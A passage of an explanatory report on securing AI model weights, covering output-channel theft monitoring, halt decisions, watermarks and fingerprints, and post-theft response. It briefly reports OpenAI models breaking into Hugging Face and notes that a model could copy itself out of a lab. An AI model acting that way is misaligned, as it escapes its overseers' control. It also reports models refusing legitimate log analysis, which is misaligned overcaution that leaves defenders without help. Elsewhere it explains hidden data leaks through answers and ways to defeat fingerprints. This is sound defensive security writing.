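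For each of four models, the score detected thieves without the seed in all 1,000 simulated streams, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A thief who also knew the seed could imitate honest errors much better. Against such a thief, the monitor detected every simulated theft on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 hidden bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which makes more rounding errors, it detected none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

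At 0.03 bits per token, a thief needs about 17 trillion tokens to send out 62.5 gigabytes. Sending a 256-bit encryption key takes only about 8,500 tokens, or about 17 long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such leaks may be too slow for a whole model but not for small secrets. The key to an encrypted backup is one such secret, so it should stay in a hardware security module and never reach the servers that answer customers.

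These checks cover only theft through the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft and hidden channels such as the timing of messages, and they assume that the trusted server and the logs are sound. An employee who copies the weights to a portable drive avoids both the output checks and the outbound limit.

### When to stop the service

Once an alarm sounds, someone has to decide whether to keep serving customers. A simple rule compares the expected costs:

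**stop when probability of theft × loss from theft > cost of the outage**

The probability is the chance that a theft is in progress and that stopping the service would prevent it. If the thief already has a complete copy of the weights, stopping the service can't protect that model, though it may protect others.

A company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter takes in about $7.7 million an hour. If the chance of theft is 1%, stopping the service for an hour is worthwhile when the theft would cost more than about $770 million. The table shows, for different losses, the probability of theft above which a stop is worthwhile.

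| Loss from theft | One-hour stop ($7.7 million) | One-day stop ($185 million) | One-week stop ($1.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 3.9% | 92% | Never |
| $1 billion | 0.77% | 18% | Never |
| $10 billion | 0.08% | 1.8% | 13% |
| $100 billion | 0.008% | 0.18% | 1.3% |

The smallest loss in the table is close to the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. But training cost is probably a poor measure of the loss, because it leaves out the business the company would lose to anyone selling the same model and the harm a thief could do with the model.

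Lost revenue is also an imperfect measure of the outage's cost. It overstates the cost when customers only postpone their work or pay by subscription, and understates it when they leave for a competitor or claim compensation.

An hour is often enough to learn whether an alarm is serious, and a one-hour stop is far easier to justify than a long one. The company can stop the service for an hour, investigate, and then apply the rule again with better information. Stronger evidence of theft may then justify a longer stop.

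### False alarms and deliberate ones

The probability in the rule depends largely on how often the alarm is false. Suppose that a real theft occurs once in ten years, and that the monitoring always detects it but also raises one false alarm a month. Then about 1 alarm in 120 (0.8%) is real. Stopping the service for an hour at each alarm costs about $93 million a year, which is worthwhile if a theft would cost more than about $930 million. With one false alarm a day, only about 1 alarm in 3,650 is real, the stops cost $2.8 billion a year, and they are worthwhile only if a theft would cost more than $28 billion. Reducing false alarms is therefore part of protecting the weights, because a company will not accept an automatic stop every day.

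A company can also stop only part of the service. If the alarm concerns one server in a thousand, taking it offline for an hour costs at most about $7,700, and spare servers may cover the work. At a 1% chance of theft, this is worthwhile if the theft would cost the company more than $770,000. Any serious estimate for a frontier model would be higher, so the company can let software isolate single servers automatically. It can shut down the whole service only when there are signs that the intruder controls many servers or the network itself.

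A thief could get around this by spreading the copying across many servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, fast enough to finish before people can react. No single server would look unusual, so the company also needs an alarm on the total data leaving all its servers.

The company can temporarily tighten the outbound limit as a step between isolating a server and stopping the whole service. It might turn off images and speech, or slow down new accounts. Reducing the thief's rate tenfold gives investigators ten times as long before the copy is complete.

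An automatic stop also gives attackers a new way to do harm. Someone who learns how to set off the alarm can cost the company $7.7 million an hour without stealing anything, and might demand money not to do so. A thief could also set off false alarms for weeks until the staff begin to ignore them, and then start copying the weights.

To guard against provoked stops, the company can require two independent signs of theft before a full stop, such as unusual outbound volume and mismatches in the output checks. The second sign takes time to arrive, so the outbound limit has to be low enough to allow for the delay. The company can also make restarting quick, so that each provoked stop does little harm. The safer way to do this is to cut the outbound connection and leave the machines running. The servers then don't have to decrypt and load the weights again, and the traces in their memory remain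 available to investigators. The company should not relax its checks to speed up a restart.

OpenAI halts a process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This rule is useful because the process stops if staff can't decide. For protecting weights, a 30-minute deadline would be acceptable at 100 megabits per second, because a thief could copy only about 2% of the uncompressed weights in that time. At 10 gigabits per second, the theft would finish well before the deadline.

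### Costs that fall on other people

The company's revenue does not measure what an outage does to its customers. A hospital or a software business may have built its daily work around the model, and an hour without it could cost them much more than they pay for it. Theft can also harm people outside the company. A fair version of the rule would include both:

**probability of theft × (company's loss + outsiders' loss) > company's outage cost + customers' outage cost**

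Leaving out these amounts can reverse the decision. Suppose a theft would cost the company $500 million and outsiders $5 billion, and the chance of theft is 1%. The company expects to save $5 million by stopping for an hour, which is less than the $7.7 million of lost revenue, so it keeps serving. Including outsiders' losses raises the expected saving to $55 million. Stopping is then the better choice unless the hour would cost customers more than about $47 million.

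To limit customers' losses, the company could keep an older or less capable model ready on separate servers and switch to it while the main model is offline. An openly published model would be ideal for secrecy, because nobody needs to steal it. Here the framework's idea of continuing in a degraded state helps protect a secret, because the degraded service doesn't use the weights the company is protecting. Customers whose work cannot wait should know in advance which model they would get.

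The people on duty also have a stronger incentive to wait than to stop the service. Everyone notices an outage, but nobody can be sure that stopping the service prevented a theft. An engineer who stops it for a false alarm has to explain the lost revenue, while one who waits may never learn that waiting was a mistake. Management should therefore set the thresholds beforehand and give the security staff authority to act on them without asking the people responsible for sales. The confusion at OpenAI in September arose over a research job, where no customer was affected, and it would probably be worse with a public service at stake.

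### Precedents for giving up a function to keep a secret

Armed forces accepted this trade long ago. Units that handle encryption machines plan to destroy them in an emergency, even though this cuts off their own secure communications. Such plans can fail for lack of time. When North Korea seized the US intelligence ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, the crew could not destroy everything, and North Korea captured encryption machines and classified papers.

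An AI company has an easier choice than the *Pueblo*'s crew. If it keeps encrypted backups elsewhere, it can erase the readable copies on its servers and restore them later, losing time but not the model. This would make sense when someone is about to seize the machines and cutting the network would no longer help. The company should measure how long the erasure takes, because an intruder with a fast connection can copy the weights in minutes.

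OpenAI's pause in 2026 is a more recent precedent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, reported that the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after the incident of 20 September and until 1 October. A leading developer therefore stopped valuable work for 11 days because a safeguard had failed. But 北京商报 reported that the pause applied only to internal research, and that ChatGPT and the public API continued as usual. OpenAI gave up progress on future models but did not cut off paying customers.

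OpenAI has since described *Control Room*, a system that tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that monitoring software sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission the next time it requests output. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored permissions that have not yet expired, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no output until it works again. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

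OpenAI built these measures to contain misbehaving models, not to prevent theft. Control Room refuses requests for a model's output, but copying the weights file involves no such request, so Control Room would not interrupt it. An equivalent control against theft would have to cut the network connection or block access to the stored file. An AI company could still copy Control Room's response to failure by making the outbound gateway close whenever its monitoring stops working. An attacker who disabled the monitoring would then cause an outage instead of being able to send the weights out unmonitored.

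## Plan what to do after a copy has been stolen

If a transfer finishes before anyone stops it, the company has permanently lost control of that model, but it can still influence how much harm follows. The framework's Recover and Adapt goals still apply in a narrower sense. The company can rebuild systems it trusts to hold its next model, and it can help others prepare for someone running the stolen one without restrictions.

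### Establish what the thief has

A thief who has taken a file of weights may not be able to run the model. Investigators should find out which files the thief took, whether they were encrypted, and whether the thief could have accessed the key.

| What the thief has | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| The encrypted weights without the key | Encrypt its own copies with a new key, then destroy every copy of the old key |
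| The key without the weights | Encrypt its own copies with a new key, then destroy every file that the old key opens |
| Part of the weights | Stop the rest from leaving, and count the stolen part toward any later leak |
| A complete, readable copy | Limit what the thief gains from it |

Destroying the old key is one of the few steps that restore secrecy after an encrypted file is stolen, because nobody can later steal the key and open the file. The company has to re-encrypt its backups with a new key first, or it will lose access to them too. It also has to destroy every copy of the old key, since anyone who steals a remaining copy could still open the file.

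Traffic records give an upper limit on how much data left over the network. If an intruder got in 14 days ago and outbound traffic never exceeded 0.66 megabits per second, at most about 100 gigabytes left. That is enough for a compressed copy of a 1-terabyte model. The company should therefore treat the theft as complete unless other records show that the intruder never reached readable weights. Traffic records don't cover anything an employee carried out on a drive.

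Investigators should check whether anything besides the weights was stolen. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of possible motives, Banerjee says that an attacker able to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's research secrets as well. Investigators may never answer some questions, as Microsoft found with its stolen signing key, so the plan should set a deadline, perhaps a few days, after which the company assumes the worst and starts warning people.

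### Remove the intruder before training the next model

While part of the weights is still inside the network, the company should cut the connection before investigating. Once a complete copy has been stolen, it can leave the connection open and quietly watch the intruder for a few days, which may reveal other footholds. This is too risky if the intruder could reach a second model in the meantime.

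The company then has to rebuild its machines from software it trusts, replace every password and key, and keep new weights off the machines until it has done both. A skilled intruder can hide in firmware or a compiler, so it may be safer to train the next model on separate hardware with different administrators.

The thief can also use the stolen model to attack its successors. With the weights, the thief can search offline for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, and some of those prompts may work on newer models from the same company. The company can run the same search on its own copy and train the next model to resist the prompts it finds.

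### Warn the people who can act

A government can investigate abroad, impose sanctions and restrict exports, none of which a company can do alone. Other AI developers need a warning because the same intruder may be in their systems. Cloud providers can watch for customers running the model, and software makers can hurry to fix flaws that the model is good at finding. All of them need to know what the model can do, and the developer is best placed to tell them.

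Companies can be slow to warn others about a security incident. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI took ten days to tell the victim. Nobody stole weights from OpenAI in this incident, but a similar delay after a theft would give the thief ten days before anyone else began to prepare.

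Hugging Face also had trouble getting AI to analyze the attack logs. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models refused, so Hugging Face's staff used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. A company that expects to use AI in an investigation should check beforehand that its chosen model will read malicious code and logs.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and beacons

NIST's Tainting technique is meant to reveal that a theft has happened and perhaps who did it. In the general catalogue, NIST's example is adding a false email address to a database. If mail arrives at that address, somebody has taken the database. A more active version embeds software in a file that "calls home" when someone opens the file.

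Such a beacon suits documents better than models. Weights are numbers and cannot send a signal by themselves, so the beacon has to sit in the accompanying software. A thief can avoid it by extracting the weights on an offline machine. Decoy files are a better place for beacons, because a decoy may trigger an alert before the thief finds the real weights.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text that a model generates. In the OpenStamp method, the owner changes the model's last layer so that it slightly favors certain words, and anyone who copies the weights also copies this change. The owner keeps an unmarked version and compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each word of a suspicious text. If the marked model gives a word a 30% chance and the unmarked one 25%, the word adds ln(0.30 ÷ 0.25) = 0.18 to a running score. Text from the unmarked model reaches a score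 of τ with a probability of at most e^(−τ), so a threshold of 4.6, which 26 such words would reach, limits the chance of mistaking its text for the marked model's to about 1%.

A fingerprint identifies the model itself. Some fingerprints are natural features of the weights, and developers plant others. Banerjee suggests training a model to react to a secret passphrase, which its developer could type into any service it suspects of running a stolen copy. The developer has to plant a fingerprint before the theft, because it cannot change a copy it no longer controls. If it gives every data center or customer a copy with a different fingerprint, a recovered copy may also show where the leak occurred.

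### When the owner sees only the answers

A thief who runs a stolen model as an online service exposes its answers but not its weights. An obvious way to remove a watermark from those answers is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) put the OpenStamp watermark into two models with 7 billion parameters, modified the models, and tried to detect the watermark in passages of 64 tokens. Storing the weights at 8 bits each, or deleting 30% of them, left detection rates of 86–95%. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the rates fell to 29% on one model and 12% on the other.

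*OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a similar decline for a different watermark on an 8-billion-parameter model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate fell from 43% after 300 steps of fine-tuning to 17% after 1,500.

These rates apply to single passages, so an owner can get stronger evidence by testing many. In Shekhar and colleagues' test, the detector flagged none of the 500 passages from each unmarked model, which suggests a false positive rate below about 0.6%. An owner who collects 100 passages would expect about 12 detections from whichever of the two fine-tuned models had the lower detection rate, and fewer than one from an unmarked model. That difference is enough to justify an investigation. But a thief can keep fine-tuning, and the compression tests were mild. The heavier compression and repair training that Brown and colleagues used might remove much more of the watermark.

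Detecting the watermark in a website's text doesn't prove that the site is running a stolen copy. If the company's public service uses the marked weights, every paying customer produces marked text, so the site may be reselling access. A mark points to a stolen copy only if the public service doesn't use it.

Planted question-and-answer fingerprints can survive ordinary fine-tuning, depending on their design. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested two earlier designs on three small models after a light form of fine-tuning. One disappeared from all three, and the other survived only on the largest, where it worked 40% of the time. The paper's own fingerprint worked every time. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that fingerprints survived almost completely after fine-tuning on general and medical conversations.

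A determined thief will look for the fingerprint, however, and Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* how easily a thief can hide one. They assumed that the thief knows the general method but not the secret questions. If a model has memorized a secret reply, its opening words are by far the most likely ones. The thief's server can skip the most likely words at the start of each answer, so the secret reply never appears and honest users get an answer in slightly different words. The server can also reject questions that look like random strings.

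Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprint designs. They defeated eight in every check and a ninth in 94% of checks. The most resistant design, a watermark that appears only in answers on certain subjects, failed in 65%. The stolen models remained useful throughout. Surviving fine-tuning is therefore a poor test of whether a fingerprint will work against a thief who controls the server.

Some tests need no planted mark. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the order of a model's training texts, which only the developer is likely to know. The test can work from a model's output alone, but that requires either a great deal of text or training several extra models.

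### When the owner can examine the weights

The owner is in a much stronger position to show that a model was copied if the thief publishes the weights or police seize them. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain in the model's internal units. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are unrelated, the matches come out in random order. Ten units would all match in their original order by chance about once in 3.6 million cases, and real models have thousands of units.

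Zhu and colleagues ran their test on all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in its original training. A thief can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. A second version puts the units back in order first, and it still detected related models after they had retrained entire layers from scratch.

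*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of recognizing descendants of the open model Llama 2. The paper's own method changes one word in a sentence, such as "never" to "always", and records how the model's attention shifts. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each word affects the processing of the others. The table gives the similarity between Llama 2 and three fine-tuned descendants, where 1 is a perfect match.

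| What the method compares | After 5 million tokens | After 13 billion | After 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights directly (PCS) | 0.998 | 0.939 | 0.505 |
| Scores for possible next words (Logits) | 1.000 | 0.703 | 0.637 |
| Internal activity (REEF) | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Shifts in attention (AttnDiff) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

The methods don't share a common scale, but AttnDiff scored unrelated model families below 0.22, so a score of 0.986 after 700 billion tokens is strong evidence of a common origin. Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, so developers of much larger models would have to repeat the tests.

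Comparing weights normally requires the original, which a company no longer has if it destroys old models so that nobody can steal them later. With AttnDiff, the company could record a small fingerprint before deleting the model. For a model with 32 layers of 32 attention units, 60 test sentences produce about 184,000 numbers, which fit in less than a megabyte. The company would also have to keep the test sentences secret, since a thief who knew them could use training to hide the model's reactions to them.

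All of these methods depend on someone outside the thief's organization seeing the model or its output. A criminal who sells access to the model risks this exposure, but an intelligence service that uses it on its own machines to find software flaws or read intercepted messages never has to show outsiders the output. Banerjee thinks that states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, partly because it would hurt them diplomatically if the world learned of the theft. A reliable fingerprint strengthens that reason and so may encourage states to keep the model private, which at least limits how many people can misuse it.

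### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted them as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another without a central server. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that offered copies or download tools. Such requests make a model harder to find and may discourage companies from building products on it, but they can't remove copies from private computers. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

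In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. According to Nasery and colleagues, it was a proprietary model that its developer had shared privately with early users. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the developer, the French company Mistral, said that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2. He did not demand its removal but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that Miqu descends from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

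Both leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately, so outbound limits at the developer would not have helped. Mistral's watermark didn't prevent the leak, and it is unclear whether it helped identify the source. Both developers responded mainly by moving on to newer models, which was easier because neither was treating the leaked weights as a dangerous secret.

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that an intruder has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak evidence that none has been stolen, since a careful thief leaves few traces and a victim has reasons to stay quiet. Public accusations have concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and requires no access to the weights. In September 2026, three US agencies said that six Chinese companies had distilled American models on a large scale, as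 eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Zhu and colleagues' test would class a distilled model as independent, because such a model starts from its own random numbers.

### Prosecution and sanctions

Legal action may achieve little even against the right person, as the case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows. Ding took thousands of pages of confidential information about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. The theft did not involve weights, as far as the public charges show. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

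In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In his ruling, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and spend two years under supervision after his release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing.

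About four years passed between the first theft and the sentencing, far longer than a new model stays ahead of its competitors. Prosecutors could also bring the defendant to court in San Francisco, which they could not have done if a foreign intelligence service had stolen the information.

Sanctions can reach further. In February 2026, the US State Department first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against foreign theft of trade secrets. The targets were a Russian citizen and two companies, one of them in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

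A US sanctions provision published on GovInfo allows measures including freezing property and placing a company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it. For stolen weights, the export restriction is probably more useful because it can make it harder for the thief to buy chips. A state that plans to use the model in secret may still consider the theft worthwhile despite these measures.

### Whether stolen weights lose their value

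A stolen model stops improving on the day of the theft, while other models keep getting better. Models with openly published weights trail the best closed ones by months. Sebastian Raschka examines this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Once an equally good model is free to download, stolen weights give the thief almost nothing. Banerjee makes this point about selling stolen weights, and adds that a thief with few chips could hardly compete on price with the original developer.

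Running costs fall quickly too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year. Someone still using the stolen model would get only the savings from better chips and software, not those from newer models.

Slowing a transfer has a second benefit because stolen weights lose value over time. Suppose open models catch up with a closed model six months after its developer finishes it. A thief who copies the weights on the first day has a six-month advantage. A thief who starts the same day but has to hide the data in ordinary answers, at a rate that takes 104 days to send a compressed copy, has less than three months left when the copy is complete.

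These arguments apply best to a thief who wants to make money. A model that can help someone build a weapon will still be able to do so in two years, though the theft may add less to the danger by then if other models have the same ability and potential victims have prepared. An old model becomes less useful for attacking software as people fix the flaws it can find, but its knowledge of biology doesn't become outdated in the same way. A thief can also fine-tune away the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

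Early access to a model may matter more than how long the advantage lasts. Banerjee considers an unreleased model especially valuable to steal if it speeds up AI research, and imagines one that makes research five times as fast. A thief who could use it at that pace for six months would complete work that would otherwise have taken 30 months, and would keep the results after the stolen weights became obsolete. The factor of five is hypothetical, and a thief short of chips would gain less, but the example suggests that a company should guard its newest internal model more strictly than the one it already sells.

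### Prevention or preparation

RAND argued in 2024 that if AI became much more capable within a few years, adequate security would require large investments starting immediately. Amodei acted on a similar view when he delayed Anthropic's next model partly to improve the security of its weights. Investing in prevention makes sense because a prevented theft leaves no harm to reduce. An early theft may also be the easiest. Banerjee suggests that attackers might get only one chance, since developers would tighten security afterwards, though he would not be surprised if they got many.

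One reason to prepare for theft is that prevention may fail against the strongest attackers. Ross and colleagues doubt that it can succeed, and RAND thought adequate protection was years away. Protection strong enough to stop them might also isolate a company's machines so thoroughly that it could not run its business, and a company under competitive pressure would be tempted to adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. But preparing is also difficult, because a developer that plans openly for theft has to admit that its defenses may fail.

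Whether security or preparation is the better investment depends on the attacker. Expected harm is the probability of theft multiplied by the harm that follows. As an illustration, if better security cuts the chance of theft by a criminal group from 20% to 2%, it removes 90% of the expected harm. If the same work cuts the chance of theft by a leading state from 90% to 80%, it removes only 11%. Preparation that reduces the harm from a theft by 30% would therefore do much less than better security against the criminal group, but clearly more against the state.

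Preparation is also useful if nobody steals the weights. If an open model will reach the same abilities within months, hospitals, software makers and governments will soon need the same defenses anyway. Preventing theft then gives them time, which helps little unless they use it to build those defenses.

Patching software is the most direct way to use that time. The developer has the model before any thief does, and usually has far more chips to run it on. It can use the model to find flaws in widely used programs and report them to the maintainers, or give the maintainers early access so they can search for themselves. But a fix protects only those who install it, and a thief needs only one unpatched flaw, so this work should begin while the model is still in testing. Patching does not protect against biological weapons, for which the equivalent would be controls on dangerous materials and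 equipment.

After a theft, the developer's own copy of the model can help defenders, for instance by examining suspicious code or predicting what the stolen copy would do. The developer would have to offer this help to organizations that could not otherwise afford it.

Limits on computing power restrict how much a thief can do with the model. Export controls are unlikely to keep a determined state from getting the one server it needs to run a single copy, but they can make it much harder to run the thousands of simultaneous copies that large-scale surveillance or automated research would require. Cloud providers could refuse to host a model that matches a stolen one's fingerprint, but the confidential computing hardware that prevents a data center's operator from reading a developer's weights would also prevent a cloud provider from recognizing stolen ones.

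## Judge whether a resiliency claim says anything about secrecy

Board members, auditors and government officials seldom see a laboratory's traffic records or access lists. They are more likely to see a claim that its systems are "cyber resilient", perhaps with a score attached. That claim can be true even if someone copied the laboratory's model weights last month, so they need to know what the score measures.

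### Scores that stay the same after a theft

Ross and colleagues give sample metrics for each of the framework's eight objectives. For Prepare, they suggest the percentage of resources backed up; for Continue, how long performance stayed below an acceptable level and how long essential functions took to return after a disruption; and for Reconstitute, the time needed to reach each milestone in the recovery plan. None of these figures would change if an intruder copied the weights and left.

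Even a metric that mentions loss may not measure loss of secrecy. *Cyber Resiliency Metrics Catalog* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2018) includes the "percentage of data irrevocably lost due to an incident". If a thief copies the weights, the owner still has the file, so the result is 0%, the best possible score.

Some of NIST's sample metrics do bear on secrecy. They include the share of sensitive data that the organization has encrypted, the time from the first warning until staff have isolated a component, and the percentage of resources that stay under access control throughout a recovery. The last matters because restoring a backup brings the encrypted weights and their key together. But each organization picks its own metrics, so a laboratory can follow the framework faithfully and report nothing about secrecy.

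### What MITRE's catalog offers

MITRE's catalog contains nearly 500 metrics and replaced a shorter one from 2012. Each entry names the objective it serves and suggests how to obtain the value. Several entries would help someone guarding model weights, though they would need to ask a further question about each.

| Metric in the catalog | Objective | What to ask as well |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who can read sensitive information | Prevent or Avoid | How many people is that? |
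| Share of activities that require two people | Prevent or Avoid | Is copying the weights one of them? |
| Share of highly sensitive data stores within reach of every part of the network | Prevent or Avoid | Which stores are within reach of only a few parts, and who controls those? |
| Amount of information a red team can recover after a deletion | Prevent or Avoid, Constrain | Did anyone search for copies that nobody had listed? |
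| Time from the decision to isolate machines until their isolation is complete | Constrain | How long did the decision take? |
| Share of high-value files with a hidden beacon | Understand | Would the beacon work on an offline machine? |
| Average time from the start of an intruder's activity to its discovery | Understand | How many intrusions came to light only by chance? |

A red team is a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

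Percentages describe a secret's exposure poorly. If 2% of a company's 5,000 employees can read the weights, that is 100 people, five times as many as RAND would allow to make a full copy. A percentage can also improve while the risk stays the same. If a company has encrypted nine of its ten copies, making ten more encrypted backups raises the encrypted share from 90% to 95%, but the one readable copy is as easy to steal as before.

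NIST starts timing the isolation of a machine at the first warning, while MITRE starts at the decision to act. In OpenAI's September incident, MITRE's measure would have excluded the time staff spent unsure whether to pause, which was most of the two-and-a-half-hour delay. Both measures exclude the time before the warning, which could be weeks for a quiet theft.

Bodeau and colleagues also distinguish measured values from values that an expert judged, such as the strength of the encryption on sensitive data. They explain that a laboratory result, such as a measured time, shows what the technology can do, while a result from real operations or a realistic exercise shows how well people can use it. An auditor should ask for the second kind, since the staff on duty may be the slowest part of the system.

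### Six questions to ask instead

The following questions are specific to weights. A laboratory should answer them separately for each model it wants to keep secret, including unreleased models.

| Question | Why it matters | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| How many readable copies exist? | A thief needs only one, so each extra copy adds risk. | An inventory, and the results of an independent search of servers, research storage and laptops |
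| Which people and processes can reach one? | Any of them could steal the weights or give an intruder a way in. | A list taken from the access-control system itself, with contractors and automated accounts |
| What is the highest possible outbound rate? | It sets how much leaves before anyone reacts. | A test transfer that tries to exceed the limit, on every route out |
| How long does it take to get from an alarm to a halt? | Data keeps leaving until the halt takes effect. | Time-stamped records of unannounced drills, including some at night |
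| Has a red team tried to take the weights, and how far did it get? | Controls that look sound separately may fail together. | The full report, with the rules, the time allowed and the amount of data that got out |
| Who may order a shutdown? | A fast switch is useless if nobody on duty may use it. | The written authority, the duty roster and the date of the last use |

Copies of a model are easy to undercount. A training run saves the model at intervals so it can restart after a failure, and a version saved near the end is almost as good as the finished model. Compressed versions made to reduce running costs also count.

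The list of processes should include AI agents as well as employees. Thiergart argues that laboratories should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat, because a model with access to the right machines could copy itself out of the laboratory.

The rules of a red-team exercise matter as much as its result. If the company put the production servers off limits, or stopped the exercise as soon as the team reached them, the exercise did not show whether the team could have copied the weights out. The team can test this without taking the real file by trying to send out a dummy file of the same size from the machine that holds the weights. This tests the outbound limit and the alarms without putting the model at risk.

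Some of these answers would help an attacker, so a laboratory may reasonably refuse to publish them. An auditor can inspect the evidence in confidence and publish the conclusion. If a laboratory refuses to show even its own board how many readable copies of the weights it has, it probably doesn't know the number.

### An invented laboratory

Imagine a laboratory that sells a 1-terabyte model to a few businesses, with 20,000 daily users between them. Its report to the board contains four figures:

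| Continuity measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Resources backed up | 99% |
| Time to restore service in the last drill | 40 minutes |
| Degraded service in the past year | 3 hours |
| Sensitive data stores encrypted | 98% |

These are good results. An auditor then asks the six questions.

| Secrecy question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Readable copies | 65, of which 40 are on the servers that run the model and 25 on research machines and laptops |
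| Access to a readable copy | 300 people and 85 automated processes |
| Highest outbound rate | 2 gigabits per second |
| Alarm to halt | 2 hours, in the only drill |
| Red team | Attacked the public website, and never tried to take the weights |
| Shutdown | Only the chief executive may order one |

The encryption figure is the most misleading. The laboratory has encrypted 98% of its 3,250 sensitive data stores, but the other 65 are the readable copies of the weights.

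To compare possible improvements, suppose that each year an intruder has a 4% chance of reaching a readable copy over the network, and each of the 300 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a copy out on a drive. A copy compressed 16-fold takes about four minutes to send out at 2 gigabits per second, so an intruder who reaches the weights almost always gets them. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.96 × 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 6.8%.

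The laboratory could lower the outbound limit to 0.15 megabits per second. Its users need only about 0.06 megabits per second on average, at ten pages of text a day each. At the new limit, the compressed copy would take 39 days to send. If the laboratory detects half of all intruders within 14 days, with the same chance of detection each day, only about 15% would stay unnoticed long enough to send the whole copy. The other main improvement is to delete the 25 research copies and cut the number of people with access from 300 to 20.

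| Change | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Restore service in 4 minutes instead of 40 | 6.8% |
| Halt a transfer 1 minute after the alarm instead of 2 hours | 6.8% |
| Delete the research copies and cut access to 20 people | 4.2% |
| Lower the outbound limit to 0.15 megabits per second | 3.5% |
| Lower the limit and cut access | 0.8% |

The two changes work best together because the outbound limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a copy out on a drive, and cutting access does little to stop an intruder on the network. The improvement would hardly show in the board's four figures. The encryption figure would rise from 98% to 98.8%, because 25 of the unencrypted copies would be gone. Service might get slightly worse if the limit delays some answers at busy times.

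A faster halt makes no visible difference here because the laboratory takes so long to notice an intruder.

The 4% and the 1 in 10,000 are guesses, and a real laboratory's figures could be several times higher or lower. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. If the chance of intrusion were 1% instead of 4%, cutting access would help more than lowering the limit, but both would still help more than the other changes. A red team's attempt to steal the weights would replace the weakest guess with some evidence, though it would not lower the risk by itself.

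### RAND's five security levels

A laboratory can also describe its security by naming the attackers it expects to stop, which is how RAND's 2024 report on model weights defined five security levels (SL). The scale in the last column describes a single operation against one target.

| Level | Attacker the defenses should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
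| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

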